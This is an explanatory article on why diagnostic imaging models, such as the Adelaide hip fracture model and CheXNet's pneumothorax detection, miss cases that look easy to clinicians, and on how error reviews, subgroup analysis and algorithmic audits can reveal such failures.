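# Why medical imaging models can fail on cases that look easy to humans, and how clinicians might detect such failures

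## What makes a scan easy, and how diagnostic models are scored

A diagnostic model is a neural network that takes in a medical image, such as an X-ray or a CT scan, and gives a score for one or more findings, like a fracture or a tumor. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared about 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices, about three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. Some of these models match or beat specialists on average but still make mistakes that a specialist would not. Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, tested a hip fracture model that outscored five radiologists on 400 X-rays. It missed a badly displaced fracture that a doctor would easily spot because the broken bone had moved well out of line.

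### How a model learns

The hip fracture model is a fairly typical example of how developers build such a network. In *Detecting hip fractures with radiologist-level performance using deep neural networks*, Gale, Carneiro and colleagues (2017) started with a decade of pelvic X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. They labelled each image as fracture or no fracture using surgical records and a keyword search of radiologists' reports, and about 95% of these labels were correct. A radiologist then reviewed the images on which an early version of the network disagreed with the label, which raised label accuracy above 99.9%. The team trained the final network on 45,492 of these images, going through the set 25 times.

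For each image, the network computes a score between 0 and 1. A formula called the loss function turns the gap between the score and the label into a penalty, and the training software slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers (1.4 million of them here) to lower the penalty. In the most common version of the formula, the penalty is −ln(*s*) for an image with a fracture and −ln(1 − *s*) for an image without one, where *s* is the score. So a fracture with a score of 0.9 gets a penalty of about 0.1, and a fracture with a score of 0.1 gets a penalty of about 2.3.

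That formula doesn't describe what a fracture looks like. An obvious break with a score of 0.1 gets the same penalty, 2.3, as a hairline crack with a score of 0.1, and in a set of 45,492 images either one adds only about 0.00005 to the average penalty. A doctor learns to follow the edge of the bone and look for a step or a gap, but the network is trained only on pixels and labels, and any pattern in the pixels that goes with the label will lower the penalty. Gale and colleagues did give the network a second label to predict, the part of the hip where the fracture lay, but that label doesn't describe the signs of a fracture either.

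The pattern may have nothing to do with the disease, and researchers then call it a shortcut. *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2018) describes a different hip fracture model, trained on 17,587 X-rays. The model did no better than chance at telling broken hips from intact ones when the patients, scanners and hospital circumstances were similar. (The Adelaide model passed a check of this kind that matched fewer variables.) Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) got networks to "predict" from knee X-rays whether a patient drank beer. The researchers' own institution, Dartmouth Health, explains that networks in such studies often pick up differences in X-ray equipment or hospital site.

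### From a score to a yes or no

A clinic usually needs a yes-or-no answer, so someone has to choose a threshold, or operating point. The model labels a scan positive if its score is above that threshold.

Suppose a model gives five diseased scans the scores 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and five healthy scans the scores 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. With the threshold at 0.50, it classifies four of the five diseased scans as positive, so its sensitivity is 80%. It also classifies four of the five healthy scans as negative, so its specificity is 80%. The clinic can change both figures without changing the model. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 raises sensitivity to 100% and reduces specificity to 60%, while a threshold of 0.75 gives a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 100%.

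To compare models without picking a threshold, researchers use the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased scan scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The ten scans above make 25 pairs of one diseased and one healthy scan. The diseased scan scores higher in 22 of them, so the AUC is 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Since only the order of the scores matters, halving all ten would leave the AUC at 0.88. But with the threshold still at 0.50, the model would classify every scan as negative and miss every diseased patient.

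A commercial model shows the same trade-off. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* (Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) tested the model on 1,670 chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals and found an AUC of 0.92. At the manufacturer's recommended threshold, the model flagged 74% of the abnormal X-rays and passed 92% of the normal ones. At a more cautious threshold, it flagged 95% of the abnormal X-rays but passed only 53% of the normal ones. The number of X-rays with urgent findings that it passed as normal fell from 28 to 4.

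Sensitivity, specificity and AUC don't show which diseased scan got the low score. In the ten-scan example, all three would be the same whether the 0.30 belonged to a faint shadow that half of all radiologists would overlook or to a tumor the size of a fist. A good score also doesn't establish how a model will behave on unusual scans. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes networks, some for medical imaging, that did equally well on ordinary test data but differed on harder stress tests. Changing the random seed, the number that sets a network's starting point, was enough to produce the difference.

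### What "easy" means

An easy case is a scan that nearly all qualified readers interpret correctly and confidently, and usually quickly. Easiness therefore depends on the human readers as well as the image.

It is possible to put a number on it. Hannemose, Sundgaard and colleagues (2022), in *Was that so hard?*, had four ear, nose and throat specialists diagnose 204 photographs of eardrums and rate how certain they were, on a scale that the researchers converted to run from 0 to 1. The difficulty of a photograph was then

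difficulty = 1 − (share of correct answers × average certainty).

If all four specialists are right and their average certainty is 0.9, the difficulty is 0.1. If all four are right but their average certainty is only 0.5, the difficulty is 0.5. This seems sensible, because a case is not easy if the specialists are unsure of their diagnosis. The score also depends on who the readers are. A second collection, of skin photographs, was read by 81 medical students, and the researchers left out one precancerous condition because they expected it to be too hard for students. A dermatologist might have found some of those photographs easy.

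Many scans are not easy by this definition. In *CheXthought* (2026), a dataset of chest X-ray readings, clinicians disagreed about whether a given finding was present at an average rate of 31.8% on a test set of 300 images. When a model's answer on such a scan is marked wrong, some clinicians may still agree with it.

Features that are easy to see can be rare in the training data. Doctors recognize a metal hip implant at a glance, yet Gale and colleagues filtered out hips with metal, so their fracture network never learned from one. But a network can learn to detect even a faint sign routinely if a hospital's archive contains thousands of examples.

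An easy finding is also not necessarily urgent. The three radiologists who graded the Dutch chest X-rays classed the wires that hold a breastbone together after surgery as clinically irrelevant, although bright metal is among the most visible things on an X-ray. They classed a collapsed lung as critical, although a small collapse may show up only as a thin line.

The Dutch study's model passed four urgent X-rays at the cautious threshold, and one of them shows why it helps to keep these ideas apart. It contained a mass at the root of the left lung, which a CT scan confirmed, and all three radiologists rated it urgent. They had the original report, so their agreement does not prove that the mass was easy to spot. Schalekamp and colleagues suspect that the model missed the mass because it detects widening of the central chest only higher up. If so, the model missed it because of the range of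 findings its developers had built it to detect, however visible the mass was.

But models and doctors mostly struggle with the same scans. In *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* (2026), Yoshida, Takamatsu and colleagues had a radiologist grade 1,847 suspected lung cancers from "very subtle" to "well visible". All three models they tested found fewer lesions as visibility fell, with the sharpest drop between the two faintest grades. The software's maker took part in that study, but other studies found a similar pattern. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, the five fractures that the model missed were mainly subtle or had not shifted out of place. And in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026), dermatologists did far worse than usual on skin images that neural networks consistently got wrong. Misses on easy cases are exceptions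 to this pattern, and a good average score can hide them completely.

### Two readers with the same sensitivity

Take 500 diseased scans, of which 450 are plain (easy cases) and 50 are subtle. A doctor and a model each miss 25.

| Reader | Plain scans missed (of 450) | Subtle scans missed (of 50) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0 | 25 | 95% |
| Model | 5 | 20 | 95% |

The model and the doctor have the same overall sensitivity. On subtle scans, the model finds 60% of cases and the doctor finds 50%. On obvious scans, the model finds 98.9% and the doctor finds all of them.

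Whether the difference matters depends on how much harm each kind of miss does. If a missed subtle case counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed plain case as *w*, the doctor's errors total 25 and the model's total 20 + 5*w*. The totals are equal only when *w* is 1. If a plain miss is five times as harmful as a subtle one, the model's total is 45.

There are two reasons to think *w* is often above 1. Obvious disease tends to be larger or more advanced. Subtle disease may also still be caught after an unclear first scan, because a doctor who is unsure can order another. Gale and colleagues estimate that 5 to 10% of at-risk patients get further imaging for a possible hip fracture. A confident "negative" on an obvious fracture doesn't prompt another scan. Small early cancers are an important exception, because they may be curable only if they are caught while still faint.

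The mismatch also helps if the doctor reads all 500 scans independently and the hospital acts on a positive from either reader. The doctor then catches the five patients with plain disease who would be sent home if the model cleared scans on its own. The only cases still missed are the subtle ones that both readers miss, which number between 0 and 20, so joint sensitivity is 96% to 100%. The hospital also gets both readers' false alarms. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, made a similar point to Knowable Magazine with an imaginary tool that finds 95% of lung nodules where radiologists find 90%. The radiologist will still catch some of the 5% that the tool missed. This benefit assumes that the doctor really examines the scans and that the model's "negative" does not sway the reading.

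The doctor's perfect record on plain scans is a simplification. Tired or distracted doctors do overlook obvious things, and Badgeley and colleagues note that most missed fractures of the spine and limbs occur because the radiologist doesn't notice the abnormality, rather than seeing it and misjudging it.

### Why success on hard scans misleads

A doctor who sees a model find a hairline crack will assume that it can also find a wide one. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) describes how people place ability and difficulty on a single scale, as designers of school exams do. They therefore treat success on a hard problem as strong evidence of high ability, and expect anyone with high ability to solve the easy problems too. This reasoning also implies that whoever is better at the hard problems is at least as good at the easy ones. The model in the 500-scan example breaks that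 rule. Although it does better on plain scans than on subtle ones, it beats the doctor on the subtle scans and does worse than the doctor on the plain ones.

Dreyfuss and Raux used school mathematics to test whether people expect an AI model to struggle with the same problems humans do. An early version of ChatGPT answered 82% of 414 problems correctly, against 67% for people, and its success did not correlate with how hard people found each problem. The 911 participants who predicted its answers still expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard. They also raised their estimates of its performance more after seeing it solve a hard problem than after seeing it solve an easy one.

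Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgments of this type across 79 kinds of task. When mistakes had serious consequences, people became overconfident in the largest models after short interactions, and those models could then do worse than smaller ones on the questions people chose to give them.

These participants were members of the public judging chatbots, not radiologists reading scans, and the evidence is mixed. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, an experiment with 577 people, errors on easy diagram-drawing tasks did not reduce reliance on the AI significantly more than errors on hard ones.

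A doctor who can spot a hairline crack can almost certainly spot a wide break. The signs are much the same, only fainter in the crack, and Hannemose and colleagues point out that doctors learn faster when they start with easy cases and work up. A network's training doesn't guarantee that it can do both. The network can come to rely on a fine texture that appears with hairline cracks but is missing where the bone has broken right through. If wide breaks of that shape were rare in the training data, the penalty for getting them wrong would have been too small to correct this.

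## A hip fracture model that beat radiologists and missed a displaced fracture

Gale and colleagues built the Adelaide hip fracture model. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then compared it with radiologists, ran it on X-rays from a hospital in California, and examined its mistakes one by one. The model did very well in the comparison, but the other two tests revealed problems that the team regarded as barriers to safe use.

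### The comparison with radiologists

The researchers had 50,363 X-ray images of single hips, taken at the Royal Adelaide Hospital between 2005 and 2015. They used 45,786 of them to develop the model, including 4,861 with a fracture. The other 4,577 came from emergency patients, none of whom appeared in the development set. The team identified fractures in these hips using X-ray reports, later CT and MRI scans, and surgical records, with at least six months of follow-up. Surgeons had operated on 91% of the 640 fractures, so most of the fracture labels are about as reliable as they can be.

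For the comparison, the team drew 200 fractures and 200 unbroken hips at random from the emergency images. Five radiologists, three of them specialists in bones and joints, read all 400 on diagnostic-quality monitors. They knew only that each patient had come to an emergency department and needed a pelvic X-ray. The model's AUC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for the radiologists combined. At a threshold of 0.62, the model missed nine fractures and raised one false alarm, giving a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 99.5%. No radiologist exceeded 94.5% sensitivity or 97.5% specificity.

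*Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (Oakden-Rayner, 2021) explains that the team used the development data to choose 0.62 as the threshold at which the model would match the best human reader's sensitivity of about 95%. Tuning the threshold on the 400 test images would have overstated the model's performance.

The scoring favored the model in another way. The radiologists could answer "definitely fracture", "no fracture", or one of two intermediate options that called for further imaging. Only "definitely fracture" counted as a positive, because the researchers wanted to know whether the model could spare patients a second scan. A radiologist who thought a fracture likely and asked for a CT was scored the same as one who saw nothing. When the researchers also counted "likely fracture" as a positive, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985, with a 95% confidence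 interval (0.958 to 1.000) that includes the model's AUC. So the model was at least as good as these radiologists at spotting fractures, and its clearest advantage was in giving a definite answer when they would have asked for another scan.

### What the error review found

Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, reviewed each of the ten errors. Six of the nine misses showed no common pattern. Two other misses and the single false alarm were in hips where the bone looked abnormal. Oakden-Rayner then searched all 400 images for hips of this kind and found six, with either Paget's disease (a disorder of bone renewal that leaves the bone coarse and misshapen) or a severe deformity of the ball of the joint. The model was wrong on three of the six, an error rate of 50%, compared with 2.5% for the whole set. This is an example of hidden stratification, in which a good average conceals poor performance in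 an unlabeled subgroup.

The remaining miss was the displaced fracture, which the model scored below 0.62 even though the outer edge of the bone was clearly broken. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) uses the hip study as its worked example and describes this kind of mistake as missing "an extremely obvious fracture". It also gives a reason to expect models and doctors to make different mistakes. Between 60% and 70% of human errors in medical imaging are failures of perception, such as not searching the whole image or stopping after finding one abnormality. A network processes every part of the image every time, so its mistakes must have other causes.

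### Shenton's line and the heat maps

To look for a cause, the team used saliency maps, heat maps laid over an X-ray to mark the regions that most influenced the score. Their method, Grad-CAM, works on a late stage of the network, where the image has become a stack of coarse grids that each respond to some visual pattern. For each grid, the software calculates how much the score would change if the grid's values rose slightly. It multiplies each grid by this figure, adds up the results, sets any negative totals to zero and stretches the final grid over the X-ray.

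The maps tended to highlight the inner edge of the neck of the thigh bone. This edge is part of Shenton's line, a curve that radiologists trace from the thigh bone to the underside of the pubic bone. In an intact hip the curve is a smooth arch, and a step or kink in it suggests a fracture. In the X-ray the model misread, the broken pieces had settled so that a plausible smooth curve still ran along the inner side. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest that the model may have treated this false Shenton's line as a sign of an intact hip.

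If the paper is right, a wide break could sometimes be harder for the model to detect than a narrow one. A slight shift leaves a small step in the curve, while a large shift can occasionally bring two edges back into line. A doctor would still see the fracture because the outer edge of the bone is visibly broken too. But the paper warns that a single error shows little.

The heat maps can't settle the matter either. They rarely lit up along the outer edge of the bone, even when that edge was broken and the model correctly reported a fracture, so a dark outer edge doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from a right one. A bright inner edge is also ambiguous, because it shows which pixels were influential and would look much the same whether the network had detected a smooth curve or a kinked one. *An Interpretable Hybrid SFNet Deep Learning Framework for Multi-Site Bone Fracture Detection* describes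 a similar pattern in a different model, whose heat maps for 145 missed fractures tended to fall on neighboring high-contrast bone edges, away from the fracture line. Most of those fractures were subtle, so misplaced heat isn't specific to misses on easy cases.

Oakden-Rayner's thesis includes a paper, written with Marzyeh Ghassemi and Andrew Beam, on the uses of such maps. They argue that a heat map cannot reassure a doctor that an individual answer is correct, but that maps from many images together can reveal that a model routinely relies on the wrong features. Their example is a skin cancer model whose maps repeatedly highlighted the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious moles. By this standard, the Adelaide maps are fair evidence that the model relies heavily on the inner edge of the bone, but weak evidence about why it missed this fracture. A more direct test would be to edit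 the X-ray so that the inner curve is also broken and see whether the model's score rises sharply.

### Why the subgroup results gave no warning

Oakden-Rayner had sorted the 200 fractures by how far the bone had moved, and the researchers calculated a separate AUC for each group in addition to the overall figures.

| Displacement | Fractures | Model's AUC | Radiologists' AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle (little or no step in the bone's edge) | 9 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
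| Mild (up to the thickness of the bone's hard outer layer) | 61 | 0.998 | 0.969 |
| Moderate (up to half the width of the bone) | 56 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Severe (more than half the width of the bone) | 74 | 1.000 | 0.946 |

Going by these figures, a badly displaced fracture is the last thing one would expect the model to miss. The explanation is that AUC measures only the order of the scores. Suppose the missed fracture was one of the 74 severe ones. Comparing each of those with each of the 200 unbroken hips gives 14,800 pairs. The missed fracture scored below 0.62 and the one false alarm scored above it, so that pair was in the wrong order. If it was the only such pair, the AUC was 14,799 ÷ 14,800, or 0.99993, which rounds to 1.000. The fracture could have scored 0.30 while the other 199 unbroken hips all scored below 0.10. The ranking would be almost perfect, and the model would still have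 labeled the patient's hip as unbroken. (The same reasoning works if the fracture belonged in the moderate row.)

Reporting sensitivity for each group would have done little to reveal the miss, because one miss in 74 is a sensitivity of 98.6%, which is better than the model's overall 95.5%. It became visible only when someone opened the image.

The radiologists' AUC was lowest for severely displaced fractures, which should be the easiest to see. The paper doesn't explain this, and the strict rule about "definitely fracture" doesn't obviously account for it. The claim that the missed fracture was an easy case rests on the judgment of the one radiologist who reviewed it, and the group figures don't support it. The judgment is still plausible because the outer edge of the bone was clearly broken.

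### The threshold at Stanford

The team also tested the model, without retraining it, on X-rays from Stanford University Medical Center. They picked 146 hip images at random and removed those with metal implants or patient details printed on the image, which left 40 fractures and 41 unbroken hips. The AUC was 0.980, not significantly different from the Adelaide result. But with the threshold still at 0.62, sensitivity fell from 95.5% to 75.0%. The model missed 10 of the 40 fractures and raised no false alarms. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues say the drop in sensitivity would make the model clinically unusable at Stanford.

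The sample is small, but the drop is too large to attribute to chance. The 95% confidence interval for finding 30 of 40 fractures is about 59% to 87%, well below the Adelaide figure.

After seeing these results, the researchers had to lower the threshold to 0.0001 to bring sensitivity back above 95%. At that threshold, the model found all but one or so of the fractures (97.4%) and correctly cleared 36 of the 41 unbroken hips (87.8%). So most of the fractures it had missed still ranked near the top, even though their scores had dropped sharply.

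A threshold 6,200 times lower sounds bizarre, but it is less so given how these scores arise. A network of this type usually computes a raw number, *z*, which can take any value, and then squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

A score of 0.62 corresponds to a *z* of about 0.5, and a score of 0.0001 to a *z* of about −9.2. A fracture with a *z* of 3 would score 0.95, and an unbroken hip with a *z* of −8 would score 0.0003. If something about another hospital's images lowered every *z* by 5, the scores would become 0.12 and 0.000002. The order of the cases, and so the AUC, would stay the same, but the fracture would fall below the threshold.

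That example shows only how such a shift could happen. In the thesis version of the study, the authors write that they had no "reasonable explanation" for what happened at Stanford, and that they would have expected a model with a stable AUC to have fairly stable sensitivity and specificity too. Differences in X-ray machines or image processing are plausible causes. Something similar may happen with other products. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, a meta-analysis of 44 studies, found a pooled sensitivity of 77% for commercial tools and 88% for non-commercial ones, with comparable specificity. All the tests of commercial tools used outside data, while some tests of non-commercial tools used the developers' own. This fits the Stanford pattern, although the two groups of tools also differed in other ways.

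The new threshold is also less reliable than it looks, because the researchers chose it on the same 81 images they used to test it, and only a few scores determined where it fell. A hospital would have to set the threshold on a larger sample of its own scans before using the model.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe the Stanford fractures by location, not displacement, so it isn't clear how many of the ten missed fractures were obvious. They were probably not all subtle, since only 9 of the 200 Adelaide fractures were, and the same proportion at Stanford would be about 2 in 40. A shifted threshold can therefore make a model miss easy cases even when nothing about the fractures is unusual.

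### How a medical algorithmic audit works

The error review was one part of a larger procedure, which Liu and colleagues call the medical algorithmic audit. An algorithmic audit is a structured search for a model's worst and strangest errors. They adapted theirs from a general framework for auditing AI systems by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues. Either the developers or the hospital can carry it out, and the steps are roughly these:

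1. The auditors define the scope by writing down what the model is for and what it should improve. The hip model was meant to find fractures in emergency patients, so that they could be admitted and operated on sooner and with less extra imaging. The auditors also name any outcomes that would be unacceptable.
2. They map the route from the patient's arrival to the treatment decision, including what happens to the image before it reaches the model, who acts on the result, and which patients might have unusual scans.
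3. They carry out a failure mode and effects analysis, a method from engineering. This means listing the ways in which the system could fail and ranking them by how severe each failure would be, how often it might occur, and how likely someone is to catch it in time.
4. They collect the test images, labels, model outputs and records of earlier tests. They don't need the model's code, provided that they can run new images through it.
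5. They measure performance in subgroups. Some of these are standard, such as age and sex, and others come from knowledge of the task, such as the type of fracture.
6. They review every error, alongside some correct answers for comparison, and look for shared features and for mistakes that seem surprising. If they find a new subgroup, they label all its members and measure the error rate, as with the six abnormal hips. They may also alter images on purpose to see what changes the result.
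7. They decide what to do and plan the next audit. Developers can retrain the model or move its threshold. A hospital can add human checks, exclude certain patients or stop using the model.

The auditors scored the severity and frequency of the hip model's failures from 1 to 4. A severity of 4 meant the failure could injure or kill a patient, and a frequency of 4 meant it happened several times a day. They left out the third score, the chance of catching the failure, because clinicians would have had trouble detecting most of the failures in the existing workflow.

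The ranking handles rare errors on easy cases poorly. Engineers usually multiply the severity and frequency scores, so a catastrophic failure that happens at most once in six months gets 4 × 1 = 4, the same as a trivial one that happens several times a day (1 × 4 = 4). Liu and colleagues say that the number should be used only to set priorities, not to measure safety.

They also distinguish a single error from a failure mode, which is a tendency to go wrong under particular conditions. Missing the displaced fracture is an error that might point to a failure mode. The errors on abnormal hips are a stronger candidate. The suggested follow-up was to monitor false alarms in deformed hips and, if the problem proved real, to exclude such patients from the model's intended use. A hospital can do that only if staff can recognize these patients before running the model. Exclusion would not help with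 the displaced fracture, because nobody can exclude obvious fractures in advance.

### How much ten errors can prove

This evidence comes from very few cases. The model made three errors in six hips, an error rate of 50% with a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 88%. Six hips picked at random would include three or more of the ten errors only about once in 4,600 tries. But Oakden-Rayner chose the group after seeing the errors, and a person who studies ten images for long enough will probably find something that several of them share.

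Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reply that an audit is meant to discover possible sources of harm, and that showing a statistically robust effect is a separate task. Liu and colleagues add that researchers should confirm any suspicious subgroup in a larger sample. This is a good answer, because one case is enough to prove that the model can miss a badly displaced fracture, which nothing in the subgroup table had suggested. But one case gives very little information about how often this happens. If it was the only miss among the 74 severe fractures, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 14.

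The small sample is a bigger problem when an audit finds nothing. If one fracture in 500 is of a type the model always gets wrong, a random sample of 200 fractures has a 67% chance of including none of that type. The review covered only the ten errors among the 400 images in the reader study. The team could have examined more errors, since the model's results on all 4,577 emergency images imply about 35 misses and a similar number of false alarms.

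The audit also depended heavily on one person. The University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (2022) names Oakden-Rayner as a lead author of both the hip study and the audit paper. Oakden-Rayner also defined the fracture types and reviewed the errors. A second radiologist might have grouped the errors differently. But researchers have little incentive to invent embarrassing failures in a model they helped build.

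The Adelaide team said they planned to run a randomized trial next. *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* is the protocol for such a trial of fracture detection at several UK hospitals. Unlike an audit, a trial can show whether patients do better on average when doctors have the software. But an error that affects one displaced fracture in 74 would barely change the average, so the error review would still be needed after a successful trial.

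### Tests of other fracture detectors in 2025 and 2026

Most recent studies have found that fracture software misses the fractures one would expect it to miss. *From subtle breaks to missed diagnoses* (Al Hajaj, Soliman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed three months of limb X-rays at an English hospital. The software missed 54 of 563 fractures, and the reviewers attributed 50 of these misses to a subtle or minimally displaced break. This error review is much larger than the Adelaide one, and it is evidence against the idea that software often misses obvious fractures. However, the reviewers sorted the errors into four preset categories: subtle fractures, old or healed fractures, overlapping structures, and growth plates or worn joints. They had no category for obvious fractures missed for no apparent reason.

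Christensen, Elsoe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in the diagnosis of hip fractures*, tested the commercial product Milvue SmartUrgences on patients aged 60 and over at two Danish emergency departments. When it gave a definite answer, it missed 5 of 191 hip fractures. Two or three of the five were in patients whom doctors had sent for an MRI or CT scan, which suggests that the X-rays were hard to read. They conclude that the software is most reliable on clearly visible fractures. A review by Glinkowski, Kamiński and Obuchowicz (2026), *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, takes much the same view of hip fracture detectors in general.

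Some studies can't test the Adelaide finding because of the cases they leave out. Salzmann, Diallo and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures*, studied 197 hip fractures in which the bone had barely moved. Commercial software missed 2 of them and marked 6 as doubtful, while radiologists had missed 15 and marked 22 as doubtful in their original reports. The researchers excluded displaced fractures, which is reasonable if the aim is to study the ones that doctors miss. The result is impressive for hard cases, but it doesn't show whether the software can also be trusted with displaced fractures.

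An older network may have had trouble with displaced fractures, which are easier to spot. According to Health Imaging's *Advanced AI spots urgent hip fractures, with potential for emergency radiology triage*, it misclassified 15 of 105 hip X-rays. A third of the errors were false alarms, and the rest were missed displaced fractures. This is a trade publication's summary and needs to be read with some care. About five-sixths of the fracture images that the researchers had labeled showed displaced fractures, so most of the misses would be displaced fractures even if the network handled both kinds equally well.

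A model can make most of its errors on easy scans even when its error rate is higher on hard ones. *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application* tested software for finding neck fractures on about 326 CT scans. Two radiologists disagreed on 25 of the scans, and the software got 10 of those wrong, or 40%. It got 19 wrong, or about 6%, of the roughly 300 scans where the radiologists agreed. Because there were so many more of these scans, they accounted for nearly two-thirds of the software's errors. Agreement between two readers is only a rough sign that a scan is easy, though, and some of the false alarms came from worn joints and old fractures.

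The finding about abnormal bone has stronger support. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* found that 326 disagreements between software and radiologists most often involved changes after surgery or unusual anatomy, such as small extra bones. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, the model's false alarms included normal growth plates in children's hips, some with scores above 0.73. A junior radiologist and an emergency physician made similar mistakes, so not all of these cases were easy.

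Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*. They tested Milvue SmartUrgences, the product in the Danish study, on 336 X-ray images of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, or brittle bone disease. Repeated breaks and repairs make these children's bones look unusual, and the developers had not specifically trained the software on such patients. The software missed 80 of 206 fractures, while seven radiologists working without it missed 41 on average.

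Pauling and colleagues also counted the cases in which at least five of the seven radiologists gave one answer and the software gave the other. The radiologists were right in 76 of these 86 cases. In 52 of the 76, the software had missed a fracture, and all seven radiologists had found 16 of those fractures. Their agreement is more direct evidence that the fractures were obvious than the Adelaide study offered, since that study relied on one radiologist's judgment. Pauling's study had no comparison group of children with ordinary bones, and about four-fifths of the fractures were already healing, so the disease may not account for the whole difference. Some children also appeared in the data more than once, so a single unusual skeleton could have produced several of the misses.

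## Collapsed-lung detectors that learned to look for the chest drain

A pneumothorax is a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall, which makes the lung partly or completely collapse. It can follow an injury or a medical procedure, or occur without an obvious cause. In the most dangerous form, a tension pneumothorax, the trapped air restricts blood flow to the heart and circulation can fail. On an X-ray, the main sign is the edge of the lung, visible as a fine line with no lung markings beyond it.

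Doctors may only monitor a small pneumothorax. For a larger one, they often insert a chest drain, a plastic tube between the ribs that lets the air out. They then take more X-rays to check that the tube is in the right place and the lung is re-expanding. As long as some air remains, these X-rays also count as positive for pneumothorax, so a patient may have one positive X-ray from before treatment and several from afterwards. An automatic alarm would be most useful on the X-ray from before treatment, because once the drain is in, a doctor already knows about the pneumothorax.

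### Splitting the X-rays by drain

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues examined a copy of CheXNet, a network that Stanford researchers had introduced in 2017. It had been trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays that software had labeled for 14 findings using radiologists' reports. Oakden-Rayner reviewed the network's mistakes, much as in the audit of the hip fracture model, and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The collection had no label for drains, so Oakden-Rayner went through every pneumothorax in the test set and labeled by hand whether a drain was present.

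It turned out that 80% of them had a drain. The network's AUC was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without, while the overall figure was 0.87. When the network reported a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time in the group with drains and 60% of the time in the group without. (The overall AUC is a little odd. If the researchers compared both groups with the same negative X-rays, it should have been the weighted average of the two, about 0.91. The paper doesn't explain the difference.)

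Suppose a test set has 1,000 pneumothoraces, 800 with drains and 200 without, and a model finds 95% of the first group and 50% of the second. It finds 760 + 100 = 860, so its overall sensitivity is 86%, but it misses half of the untreated patients, who need the alarm. If the hospital collected more follow-up X-rays, so that 950 of the 1,000 had drains, overall sensitivity would rise to about 93% with no change in the model.

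Reviewing errors was one of three methods that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried for finding weak subgroups. Another was to choose the subgroups in advance and label every case. On 643 hip fractures from Adelaide, this labeling revealed that the model's sensitivity was 90.0% for subtle fractures, compared with 98.1% overall and 99.6%, or one miss, for the 228 severely displaced fractures. Labeling in advance works well for subgroups that a radiologist would think of, such as subtle fractures, but it can't reveal a problem with chest drains if nobody thinks to label them.

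The remaining method was automatic. A network reduces each image to a long list of numbers just before it gives a score, and images it handles similarly get similar lists. The researchers used k-means clustering, a standard algorithm, to sort the pneumothorax X-rays into groups with similar lists, then compared the groups' error rates. Only 17% of the X-rays in the high-error group had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error group. The software had roughly separated treated from untreated patients without any information about drains. The same method failed on a set of bone X-rays, where metal implants were about equally common in both groups. Even when the method works, a radiologist has to look at the groups and recognize what sets them apart.

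Hospital databases are unlikely to do this job instead, because they record age, sex, scanner type and similar details, but rarely record what else is visible in the image. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) treats this as an unsolved problem, noting that the subgroups in which a model fails often don't match the information developers have on file.

### How training rewards the drain

The shortcut starts with the label "pneumothorax", which covers both treated and untreated patients and doesn't specify that the network should detect the air around the lung.

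The drain is also much easier to detect than the air. It is a thick tube, usually with a bright stripe that manufacturers add so that doctors can find it on an X-ray, whereas the edge of the lung can be as thin as a hair. Developers also shrink X-rays before feeding them to a network, which makes fine lines even fainter. In *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays*, Taylor, Mielke and Mongan (2018) used images of 512 by 512 pixels because their radiologists had trouble seeing pneumothoraces at 256 by 256, a common size for such networks.

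The training loss then falls whether the network learns to recognize the collapsed lung or the drain. For example, a training set might contain 1,000 X-rays with a pneumothorax, 800 of them with drains, and 1,000 without a pneumothorax, 100 of them with drains. A network that has learned nothing gives every X-ray a score of 0.5, for an average penalty of 0.69. If it learns only to recognize drains, its best score for the 900 X-rays with a drain is 800 ÷ 900, or 0.89, because 800 of them are positive. Its best score for the other 1,100, of which 200 are positive, is 200 ÷ 1,100, or 0.18. These scores reduce the average penalty to 0.42, even though the network still can't recognize a collapsed lung.

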